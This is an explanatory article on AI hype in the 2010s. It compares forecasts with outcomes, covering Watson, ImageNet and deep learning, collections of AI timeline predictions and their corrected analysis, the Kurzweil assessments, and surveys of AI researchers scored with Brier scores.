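# AI hype in the 2010s: what was predicted, what happened, and how the critics fared

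## What was expected of AI in the 2010s, and how expectations can be checked

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to build machines that can do things people need intelligence to do, such as recognising a face or translating a sentence. Around 2010, when the field was more than fifty years old, a series of public successes renewed newspapers' and investors' interest in it. Researchers, companies and journalists then made many claims about what AI would soon do, and critics dismissed many of them as hype. Neither side was always right. Several carmakers announced self-driving cars for 2020 and missed the date, while programs learned to play the board game Go, and later to write fluent prose, sooner than most forecasters had expected.

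Comparing the claims with what happened is hard because most of them were so vague that almost any outcome would fit.

### The events that raised expectations

In October 2010 Google revealed that it had been running self-driving cars on California roads for months. Weintraub (2010) reported in *Would you let Google drive you to work?* that the cars had covered over 140,000 miles, and that most experts thought such cars were at least eight years away from ordinary streets. The Associated Press (2010) reported in *Google tests cars that can steer without drivers* that a backup driver always sat behind the wheel.

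Four months later Watson, a question-answering computer built by IBM, beat the two most successful players in the history of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*, finishing with $77,147 to their $24,000 and $21,600. IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion* explains that Watson ran hundreds of algorithms on each clue, scored the candidate answers against the evidence for each, and buzzed in only when enough of the algorithms agreed. It could still make bad mistakes, such as answering "Toronto" under the heading "US Cities", with five question marks to show its low confidence. IBM hoped to sell the technology to hospitals and call centres, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Watson wins ‘Jeopardy!’ finale* (2011).

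In June 2012 a Google team led by Andrew Ng and Jeff Dean described a neural network (a program loosely modelled on connected brain cells) that ran on 16,000 processors and had more than a billion connections. They fed it still images from YouTube videos without telling it what any of them showed, and one of its artificial neurons came to respond strongly to pictures of cats. Dean and Ng (2012), in *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, reported a 70 percent relative improvement on a standard image test. That figure makes the result sound slightly better than it was, because accuracy on the test, which covered some 20,000 kinds of object, was still only 15.8 percent, as Markoff (2012) noted in *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs*. Ng was cautious at the time, and told the New York Times for Markoff's *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat?* (2012)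 that "my gut feeling is that we still don't quite have the right algorithm yet".

The result that mattered most to researchers came later that year, in the ImageNet contest. Entrants trained a program on about 1.2 million labelled photographs and had it sort new ones into 1,000 categories. An answer counted as an error if the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won with an error rate of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up, according to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), a reprint of their 2012 paper. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), written by the contest's organisers, calls this a turning point for large-scale object recognition. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces the best error rate from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.57 percent in 2015.

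The ImageNet results were strong evidence that one method had become much better at labelling photographs of the kind in the contest. Whether they showed more depends on how well the contest represented vision in general, and its 1,000 categories were a rather particular selection. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) argues that ImageNet also changed how researchers judged methods, contrary to the usual story that the contest simply revealed the better one. By this account, researchers began to judge methods mainly in settings with plentiful data and computing power, where the winning method does best.

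### Deep learning

That method was deep learning, which means machine learning with neural networks of many layers. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), three of its pioneers, describe the training roughly like this. The network receives a picture and produces a score for each possible label. At first the scores are useless. A formula measures how far they are from the right answer, and a procedure called backpropagation works backwards through the layers to calculate how the error would change if each of the network's adjustable numbers, its weights, went up or down slightly. The computer adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over a very large number of examples. Researchers then test the network on pictures that were not used in training. In a trained network, the first layer typically detects edges, the next detects small arrangements of edges,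 and later layers respond to parts of objects and whole objects. The network learns these features during training, without engineers designing them.

Several groups had worked out backpropagation by the mid-1980s, long before 2012. It disappointed its advocates then because, as Krizhevsky and colleagues put it, deep networks "needed far more labeled data and hugely more computation". This history helps in judging the decade's forecasts. LeCun and colleagues expected many more successes in the near future because the method needs little engineering by hand, so it improves as data and computing power grow. Outsiders could examine that reason, while most predictions of the time came without one they could examine.

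### Two earlier waves, and the "AI winter"

Older researchers had seen this kind of excitement before. The first wave ran from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, to the early 1970s. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. By 1973, official reviewers in Britain and the United States had reached very negative conclusions about the field's prospects, and both governments cut funding sharply, as Mitchell (2021) recounts in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*.

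The second wave came in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules written by human specialists. One of the successes, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, concludes that this wave was mostly about useful narrow products rather than machines with the full range of human ability. It still ended badly. Expert systems failed in situations their rules did not cover, because the specialists who wrote the rules relied on common sense that they never wrote down. Mitchell, who finished a doctorate in 1990, was advised not to use the words "artificial intelligence" on job applications.

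The term "AI winter" now covers any period in which funding for AI and interest in it collapse after disappointed expectations. It was in use before the second such collapse. Drew McDermott of Yale opened a panel discussion at a 1984 conference, printed as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), by describing a worst case in which, within five years, autonomous vehicles "fail to roll", every start-up fails, the money disappears and everybody renames their research projects. He said some people were calling this the "AI Winter".

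People often cite the speech as a prophecy, but McDermott added that neither this scenario nor a milder version of it was very likely. Mitchell quotes the speech at length but omits that sentence. Mitchell dates the start of a winter to about five years later, so McDermott described the event well but underestimated its likelihood. Other panellists were even more optimistic. Ron Ohlander, from the American military research agency DARPA, expected government funding to hold up and probably grow. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University doubted that disappointed customers would leave, and said they would "simply become better informed".

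Roger Schank, another Yale researcher on the panel, was gloomier. Ten years earlier, a colleague had warned Schank against promising too much, and Schank had replied that the work would take ten years. "It's been ten years," Schank said. "I haven't done them." He advised anyone who heard that a company was starting an AI effort to ask, "When do you expect what?"

### What counts as hype

Definitions of "hype" vary widely in scope. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, uses a strict definition, under which AI hype is any claim about performance, story about capabilities or description of a system that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Empirical support means well-designed, reproducible research, described in exact language, whose results hold outside the original experiment. Theoretical support means a proof from statistics or mathematics.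 *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) quotes with approval a looser definition, "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance". *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) focuses on promises about the future that raise expectations and often end in disappointment.

Some claims are easy to classify. The 15.3 percent error rate on ImageNet is a measurement, so it is not hype under either the strict or the looser definition. After Watson's win, the trade publication CRN (2011) suggested in *IBM's DeepQA Computer Watson Flexes AI Muscle On Jeopardy!* that the date might go down in history as the day computers matched or surpassed human intelligence. That is hype under any definition, because a quiz tests only a small part of human intelligence.

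IBM's description of Watson as "capable of understanding questions posed in natural language" is a less clear case of hype. Thais would count it, having objected to this use of "understanding" when the evidence is a test score. Under the looser definition it could be argued either way, because Watson did answer the questions. In 2015, nobody could have proved the forecast by LeCun and colleagues of many more successes. Under a literal reading of the strict definition, that forecast would be hype, as would nearly every other forecast, including those that came true.

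So the strict definition is good for auditing a research paper but clumsy for judging predictions. The looser one is hard to apply because calling a claim inflated requires knowing what the technology can really do, which is usually the point in dispute. For comparing predictions with later events, it works better to call a claim hype when it goes beyond what the evidence available at the time supports. Under this definition, a claim can be hype even if it later comes true, and a careful forecast that fails is not hype.

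### What makes a claim checkable

A forecast needs a stated event, a date, a probability and a judge both sides accept before others can grade it. Few forecasts in the history of AI have had all four.

A 1957 talk by Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, shows why predictions need dates. Muehlhauser quotes two claims from it. The first was that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", which can never be marked wrong because it sets no date. The second was that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. That prediction failed, since IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the champion Garry Kasparov until 1997. Simon also predicted that within the same ten years a computer would write music that critics accepted as having "considerable aesthetic value". This prediction has a deadline but is still hard to check, because Simon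 did not say which critics, or how many, had to accept the music.

A prediction with a date is still hard to check if the event it predicts is vague. When Google's cat network appeared, David Bader of Georgia Tech told Markoff of the New York Times that a simulation as large as the human visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight, "may be within reach" by the end of the decade. It is hard to think of anything that could have happened by 2020 to refute this, because "within reach" doesn't describe a specific event and "may" allows for the possibility that it won't happen.

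Forecasters leave out probabilities more often than any other part of a forecast, and without them it is easy to read too much into a single miss. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, would arrive within the twentieth century. None did, but someone who calls an event slightly more likely than not should be wrong nearly half the time, so this miss counts only lightly against Good. Judging a forecaster fairly takes many forecasts and a scoring rule. A common rule is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

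It must also be clear whether the event concerns capability, meaning what a system can do in a test, or deployment, meaning what is in routine use. The gap between them can be long. By October 2010 Google's cars could drive themselves on public roads, with a person ready to take over, but no member of the public could ride to work in one. At the 1984 panel, an audience member asked for the names of expert systems in successful operation, apart from the famous R1, and said, "I don't see any." John McDermott could name several but did not know how much their owners used them, and he thought that moving AI into real workplaces would take a few more years.

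According to Thais, one cause of the delay is that a program that reads medical images well at one hospital may fail at another, because the test data did not represent the second hospital's patients or equipment. The delay is not always long, though. A deep network for speech recognition set records in 2009, and systems developed from it were in Android phones by 2012.

### One claim, read two ways

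In November 2012 Markoff wrote that advances in deep learning offered "the promise of machines that converse with humans". The claim is typical of the decade in that it gives no date or probability and describes an event that could mean several things. To check it, one could set a deadline of 31 December 2019 and try to define the event precisely.

A generous version would be that, by that date, a product on general sale will reply to spoken questions in ordinary language. Anyone with a smartphone could check this prediction and find it true. But a forecaster who chose this wording would have risked nothing, because it was already true when the article appeared. Markoff mentions that Apple's voice assistant Siri already used the technology.

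A demanding version would be that, by the same date, a program open to the public will hold a half-hour conversation on any subjects the user picks, and most of a panel of ordinary users will agree that it followed the conversation as well as a person would. This version is almost certainly false. In mid-2021 Mitchell still listed conversational companions among the long-promised technologies that had proved "much harder than many people expected", and named carrying on a conversation as one of the hardest things for a machine to do.

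Suppose a forecaster had put 80 percent on "machines that converse with humans" by the end of 2019. Under the generous wording, the Brier score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, which is excellent. Under the demanding wording, it is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, far worse than the 0.25 that a 50 percent forecast would have earned. Only the wording differs, so anyone who writes it afterwards can decide whether the forecast looks good or bad, and sceptics are as tempted to do this as enthusiasts.

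The deadline matters just as much. With a deadline of 2025 instead of 2019, the demanding version would very probably have come true. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Within a few years of its release, such programs could hold long conversations on almost any subject.

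## Collections of published predictions

To study how well people predict AI, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter collected 257 predictions published since 1950. They did this for the Singularity Institute, an American non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of the predictions, 95 were timelines, meaning forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) concluded from these timelines that experts had added nothing to the question. Part of that conclusion rested on a misread spreadsheet column, but other findings in the paper hold up.

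Readers can learn little about accuracy from a collection like this, because by 2012 only 15 of the forecasts had failed and most of the others had years left to run. They can use it to check whether forecasters agree with each other and whether their dates follow a suspicious pattern. The collection is also small. The research project AI Impacts counted around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI made by 2018, including survey answers, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

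### From statements to dates

People rarely state predictions in a form that is easy to compare, so Armstrong reduced each one on the list to a single year. Armstrong used the midpoint for a range, the named year if a forecaster gave it a 50 percent chance, and the median expert's answer for a group. Armstrong did not adjust the dates of predictions about AI slightly below or far above human level. Phrases such as "within thirty years" required judgement because they could describe either a range or an end date.

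These rules can separate predictions that mean much the same thing. Someone who expects AI "in about 100 years" probably agrees with someone who expects it "within about 100 years", but the midpoint rule could put them fifty years apart. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives this example and tries another method, which records the latest year by which a statement implies AI is still unlikely and the earliest by which it implies AI is likely. AI Impacts also removed duplicates, survey results and some entries that were not about general AI, and made a few additions, which reduced the total from 95 predictions to 65. The median year did not depend much on the method. It was 2030 under Armstrong's rules, both before and after the cleaning, and 2033 or 2037 under the alternative.

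Forecasts commonly differ by fifty years, and experts disagree with each other as much as non-experts do. Many of these forecasters will therefore be wrong by decades, whatever happens. This is the paper's most solid finding, and it doesn't depend on a theory about why people choose the dates they do.

### Two folk theorems

Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular jokes about AI forecasts. One is the Maes-Garreau law, the claim that experts predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. The law appears to be false. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait.

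The other joke is that AI is always about twenty years away, soon enough to make the work sound important but too distant to embarrass the forecaster. Armstrong and Sotala found some support for this. Of the predictions they classed as expert, 21 out of 62 fell between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. They called the expert figure "weak evidence" of a preference for that range, which seems about right, since two thirds of the predictions lay outside it.

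Even a clear cluster would not prove that the predicted date keeps receding, because most of the predictions come from a single twenty-year period, and people who sincerely expected AI around 2030 would produce the same cluster. A proper test needs forecasts from many decades, and these hardly exist. Muehlhauser notes that the collection contains only three individual forecasts from between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power. Some individual forecasters did move their dates. In 1962, for example, I. J. Good guessed 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his guess to about 1994, give or take ten years.

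Armstrong and Sotala thought it damning that the 15 failed predictions showed much the same pattern as the rest. But 15 is a very small sample, and it excludes most long-range forecasts because a prediction could only have failed by 2012 if its date had already passed.

### The misread column

The most striking claim in Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper was that expert and non-expert predictions looked almost identical. In May 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they had never compared experts with non-experts. She explains that their public spreadsheet did not record who was an expert, only how each person had arrived at a prediction, and that "expert authority" was one of the eight possible labels.

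That label seems to cover experts who gave a date from intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. An expert who argued from a model was therefore counted as a "non-expert". The spreadsheet had 62 entries with the label and 33 without, which match the paper's counts of experts and non-experts. Five people, including Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were counted in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

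Grace did not have time to redo the analysis with everyone classified correctly, but Armstrong supplied replacement figures for four groups. One group is researchers who work directly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with the breadth of human ability.

| Group | Predicted AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
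| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups no longer look alike, but they are tiny. The percentages fit groups of about 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, which would make the 13 percent for "others" a single forecast. The figures also don't show who is right. AGI researchers may expect AI soon because they know the problem best, or they may have chosen the work because they already expected it.

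The correction does not affect Armstrong and Sotala's separate reason for doubting experts. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when a task repeats and they quickly learn whether they were right, but nobody forecasting human-level AI gets that kind of feedback. Building human-level AI may also depend on new ideas, which are much harder to schedule than hard work. Armstrong and Sotala compared forecasting it to guessing when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture that was then unsolved. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) still lists the absence of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

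The withdrawn result has persisted too. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated it before anyone had found the mistake. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), published nine years after Grace's post, cites the finding that expert predictions "are indistinguishable from non-expert predictions" without mentioning the correction. It uses the finding to argue for caution about timelines, which the disagreement among forecasters would justify anyway.

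### What the experts said when asked

More than a third of the cleaned collection comes from one series of email interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted with 37 experts in 2011 and 2012. Kruel asked them by what year they would give a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of AI at least roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, assuming no catastrophe halted progress. This question was better than most because it used probabilities and specified which abilities counted.

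AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* reports median answers of 2025, 2035 and 2070, though only 20 of the 37 interviewees gave all three numbers. In AI Impacts' comparison of groups, the AGI researchers Kruel interviewed had a median of 2031 and the other AI researchers 2062, so a different mix of interviewees would have moved the overall median by many years.

The longer answers also show that people were predicting dates for different events. Nils Nilsson, a veteran of the field, proposed asking instead when AI could do around 80 percent of human jobs at least as well as people do. Pei Wang, an AGI researcher, took "roughly as good as humans" to mean that a machine would "follow roughly the same principles" to process information, even if its abilities differed. Nilsson and Wang might have given the same year, and AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) points out that a brief survey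 would have hidden the difference between their answers.

Kruel also asked how likely badly designed AI was to cause human extinction. Pat Hayes answered, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Tim Finin put the probability at one in a thousand. Michael Dyer considered the loss of human dominance "a foregone conclusion" and thought survival would depend on whether "our robot masters decide to keep some of us around". Most of those interviewed seem to have found extinction implausible, but it would be hard to call their answers an expert consensus.

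### How the early hype has been retold

For the first decades of AI, the evidence is mostly a few famous quotations. Muehlhauser traced many of them to their original sources and concluded that the optimism of 1956 to 1973 was real but that later writers often exaggerate it.

These collections often include Herbert Simon's 1960 forecast that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". The Google DeepMind paper quotes it as an example of misprediction. Simon went on to say that people would keep their greatest relative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and some face-to-face services, so Muehlhauser doubts that Simon had fully human-level AI in mind. This context softens Simon's forecast about jobs, but it does less to soften his claim about what machines would be capable of, which was wrong by any reasonable reading.

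The MIRI collection lists the journalist Brad Darrach under "expert authority", so Armstrong and Sotala counted him among their experts. In 1970 Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and later called the quotation "made up". Darrach wrote that Shakey, a robot at Stanford, could travel about the Moon for months on its own, but it could barely get down a straight corridor. The article also called the computing pioneer Alan Turing "Ronald". These errors don't prove that Minsky was misquoted, but they make the article poor evidence of what AI researchers believed.

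Muehlhauser also sorted the 65 cleaned forecasts by origin. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from Kruel's interviews. Muehlhauser gives 29 for the remainder, which must be a slip, since the total would then be 75. Muehlhauser also says the first three groups make up about 70 percent, which implies a remainder of 19.

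The people who built the collection had ties to some of its sources. MIRI commissioned the search. It had also created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of its founders belonged to the futurist circle. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers with other contacts, for example in machine learning, would have found a rather different set of forecasts.

### Predictions that came due

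Armstrong and colleagues' 2014 paper assesses older predictions, including one by experts that turned out worse than one by an outsider. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop were among the best-qualified people alive, and their proposal divided the problem sensibly into parts. But they were badly wrong to think that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, predicted that the excitement would fade because computers could not cope with ambiguity and context. He was largely right about the programs of the time, but went too far in suggesting that digital computers were near their limit. Armstrong and colleagues chose these cases because they were famous, so they don't show how often outsiders beat experts.

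A larger test used Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which described the technology of 2009 and 2019 in detail. Armstrong split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on two internet forums to rate them. Eighteen people signed up and nine did the work, according to *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details*. They rated the statements in random order on a five-point scale, counting as correct any prediction that had come true by 2011.

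*Assessing Kurzweil* reports 531 ratings of Kurzweil's predictions, of which 27 percent were "true", 15 percent "weakly true", 14 percent "weakly false" and 32 percent "false". The raters could not decide on the other 11 percent. A separate group of volunteers was harsher, with 30 percent of its ratings on the true side and 57 percent on the false side. Armstrong and colleagues give that group less weight because its procedure was looser. Kurzweil's own count was 102 correct out of 108.

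In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers. The instructions, posted in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, were to rate only accuracy, however trivial or daring the prediction. This time about half of the ratings were "false", and only about a quarter were "true" or "weakly true". Some of the drop may come from stricter marking, since the 2019 predictions got no two-year allowance, but many of the misses were not close. The volunteers unanimously rejected five statements about lifelike virtual reality and three-dimensional phone calls.

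These percentages depend heavily on how one divides the book into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list has this as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. A single mistaken idea about virtual reality, by contrast, produced a series of misses.

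The scores also lack a baseline. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found this problem in most old forecasting exercises. Without a baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time, nobody can tell whether the questions were hard. Armstrong considered 42 percent impressive for ten-year predictions as specific as Kurzweil's, which may be fair, but he formed that impression after the outcomes were known. The gap between Kurzweil's own marks and everyone else's is easier to interpret, and it is a good reason not to let forecasters grade themselves.

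### Who publishes a date

All these collections leave out people who never published a date, who probably differ from those who did. A forecast of human-level AI in twenty years is exciting news, but someone who expects it in a century or two, or has no idea when to expect it, has little reason to write an article about it. Optimists are also more likely to enter the field.

AI Impacts tried to measure the effect by comparing published statements with surveys of similar people. Surveys such as the one in Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* also reach people who would not have volunteered a forecast. The survey dates were about a decade later, although the gap varied a lot between groups and in one case the survey dates were slightly earlier. AI Impacts estimated that the optimism of people who choose to work on AI might account for about two more decades, but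 this is little better than an informed guess.

Published predictions differed widely from many researchers' views in the early years. The six pre-1980 predictions in the cleaned collection all put human-level AI less than thirty years away. Muehlhauser describes a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, in which 42 percent thought it was more than fifty years away, though few of them would have had any reason to say so in print.

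Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain nothing about how fast the field would move. Even well-known doubters tended not to name a year. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines smarter than people was "a long way in the future". He gave no date, so Wang and Potter had no timeline to count.

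## Surveys of AI researchers, scored against events

Surveys reach people like Shannon who never publish a date, and their organisers can set the wording and choose whom to ask. The most useful survey of the 2010s, from 2016, asked researchers when AI would manage 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a school essay, and many of the dates they gave have now passed. Two people graded the answers in 2023 and found them fairly accurate, though that result depends a lot on which version of the question is graded. As of the end of 2026, the researchers' worst known errors were predicting mathematical abilities decades later than they arrived.

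### Müller and Bostrom's poll

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, polled four groups in 2012 and 2013 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. They asked respondents to estimate the years by which there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine able to match an ordinary person in most professions.

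| Group | Answers | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 |

The overall median of 2040 makes the field look more optimistic than most of these groups were. It matches the median of the AGI group, who supplied 42 percent of the answers and had chosen to attend conferences about human-level AI. The most-cited authors come closest to what people usually mean by "leading experts", but only 29 of them replied. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences attended by the first two groups, which probably explains those groups' higher response rates. The survey's medians also leave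 out anyone who ticked "never", as 28 people did for the 90 percent question.

The audience at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop gave a very different answer. The organisers asked when, at the earliest, machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 41 percent chose "more than 50 years" and another 41 percent chose "never". Some of the gap comes from the wording, because "every aspect of human intelligence" is a harder target than "most professions".

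### The surveys of 2016 and 2019

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed a better-defined population. In May and June 2016 they wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied. They defined high-level machine intelligence more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, as the point at which machines working without human help could do every task better than people and at lower cost.

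Each respondent gave three points, for example the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of the event. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through each person's points and averaged the curves. The combined curve reached 50 percent after 45 years, in 2061, but people who had taken their first degree in Asia expected the event in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74.

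The survey's forecasts can be checked against events because it asked about 32 milestones. Each of the 352 respondents saw only four of them, so between 24 and 52 people answered each question. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording. Respondents had to say when each task would be "feasible", which meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Half of them gave years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years.

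Baobao Zhang, who had worked on the 2016 survey, led another in late 2019, described in *Forecasting AI Progress*. Zhang and colleagues wrote to 2,652 authors from the same two conferences and got 296 usable sets of forecasts. This time human-level AI meant machines that could collectively do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The median forecast was 2060. When they reanalysed the 2016 answers by the same method, they got 2058.

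This stability is a little odd, because the definition had become easier and the researchers had become much more optimistic about some very hard tasks. Of the 18 milestones in both surveys, 13 had moved closer. The date for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, moved 29 years earlier, and the date for writing a best-selling novel almost 25. These shifts are more notable because the 2019 respondents were estimating when a laboratory would achieve the task and make it public, which should come later than when it becomes "feasible". Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 49 of the original respondents again. Their combined date for human-level AI moved later, from 2062 to 2076, although the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

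### How Levermore scored the milestones

Levermore (2023), then at the research group Rethink Priorities, graded the 2016 milestones in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey, and calculated a Brier score. He used only the answers that gave years for fixed probabilities. Because "feasible" allows a laboratory up to a year to do the work, he treated anything publicly achieved by February 2023 as feasible five and a half years after the survey. He then scored the probability the median researcher had given for that point.

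The survey did not ask how likely each milestone was within five and a half years, so Levermore rounded down to the highest probability whose forecast date had passed. If even the 10 percent date was still in the future, he rounded up to 10 percent.

| Milestone | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Probability used | Reached by February 2023? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 1, 3, 5.5 | 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
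| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2, 4, 6 | 50% | No | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 |
| Write simple programs in Python | 3, 10, 20 | 10% | Yes | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 |
| Write a New York Times best-seller | 10, 30, 50 | 10% | No | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |

The average of these four is 0.27. The average over all 32 milestones is 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50 percent. Levermore estimated that the researchers had expected AI to reach about nine milestones by then, and judged that it had reached ten.

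More than 70 percent of the total penalty comes from six milestones that arrived when the rounded forecast was only 10 percent. Levermore acknowledged that some of this penalty is unfair to the researchers. Drawing a straight line between their 10 and 50 percent dates gives the Python programs milestone about a 24 percent chance, which would have reduced its penalty from 0.81 to 0.58.

Even so, 0.21 is not very impressive. A forecaster who gave every task the same 28 percent chance, which also implies nine successes, would have scored 0.22. The researchers did have some idea of which tasks would come first. AI had reached four of the eight milestones they rated at 50 percent or more, and only six of the other 24. But they lost most of this advantage because the probabilities they gave those six were, after rounding, so low.

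Levermore also tested whether the researchers would have scored better with different dates. Making every predicted wait 1.5 times as long would have worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both figures), and shortening every wait by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.29. He took this as modest evidence that their timing was about right. That evidence is probably weaker than it looks, because recalculating from his table with his stated rounding rule gives only 0.24 for the later dates and 0.25 for the earlier ones.

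The word "feasible" also makes grading difficult, because a task can be feasible without anyone having done it, and a grader sees only what laboratories have published. Levermore said that his count was therefore probably too low. The undercount is probably worst for tasks with little commercial value, such as playing the mobile game Angry Birds.

### The high-school essay

The blogger Scott Alexander did the second grading, in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He dated each achievement and compared it with the median year. His list of successes matches Levermore's except for one milestone, writing a school history essay that would earn high marks without setting off plagiarism detectors.

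Levermore marked this as not reached. In the comments under *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, he said he could find no essay written entirely by ChatGPT that had earned high marks, and that one teacher had given two such essays 9 out of 20 or lower. He then had ChatGPT write an essay on the survey's own example topic, whaling and the industrial revolution. A friend who taught history gave it 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high grade. He later wrote that GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, probably did meet the standard.

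Alexander said AI reached the milestone in 2023. The researchers' median forecast was also 2023, so he scored it as an exact hit and called the survey's accuracy "mind-boggling".

This hit is partly luck, because it depends on which version of the question is scored. The 2023 date comes from the researchers who gave years for fixed probabilities, roughly half of the 42 people who saw the essay question. The others gave only a 25 percent chance within ten years and did not reach 50 percent until 2036. Grace and colleagues combined the two groups' answers and published a date of 2026. A grader could therefore score the forecast as exactly right, three years too late or thirteen years too late, depending on the date used.

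In the final version of Levermore's grading, counting the essay as a success raises the score to 0.24, barely better than predicting 50 percent for every milestone. He told a commenter that the score would be 0.21, but that figure seems to come from an earlier version, which gave 0.19 before he corrected two other milestones.

Alexander counted six milestones as early and six as late, with no sign of bias either way. The six late ones are hard to reproduce from his table, which shows five milestones overdue by the end of 2022 and three more that arrived between six months and a year after their date. The comparison was also premature, because all six early arrivals had a median date of 2026, and in 2023 a milestone due in 2026 could count as early but not yet as late.

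*Forecasting AI Progress*, by Zhang and colleagues, had already scored the 2016 survey against events up to January 2022. It found that respondents had expected AI to reach about four milestones by then and that AI had reached two, poker and the full set of Atari video games. But Levermore and Alexander both marked the Atari milestone as not reached.

### The 2022 rerun

Alexander wrote that he would have been in awe of the 2016 researchers if not for the results of a repeat survey. Grace's team ran it in the summer of 2022, asking the same questions of authors from the same two conferences, and about 740 people answered. By Alexander's count, AI reached nine of the milestones earlier than the new median dates and none on time or late. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10 percent chance of coming that early.

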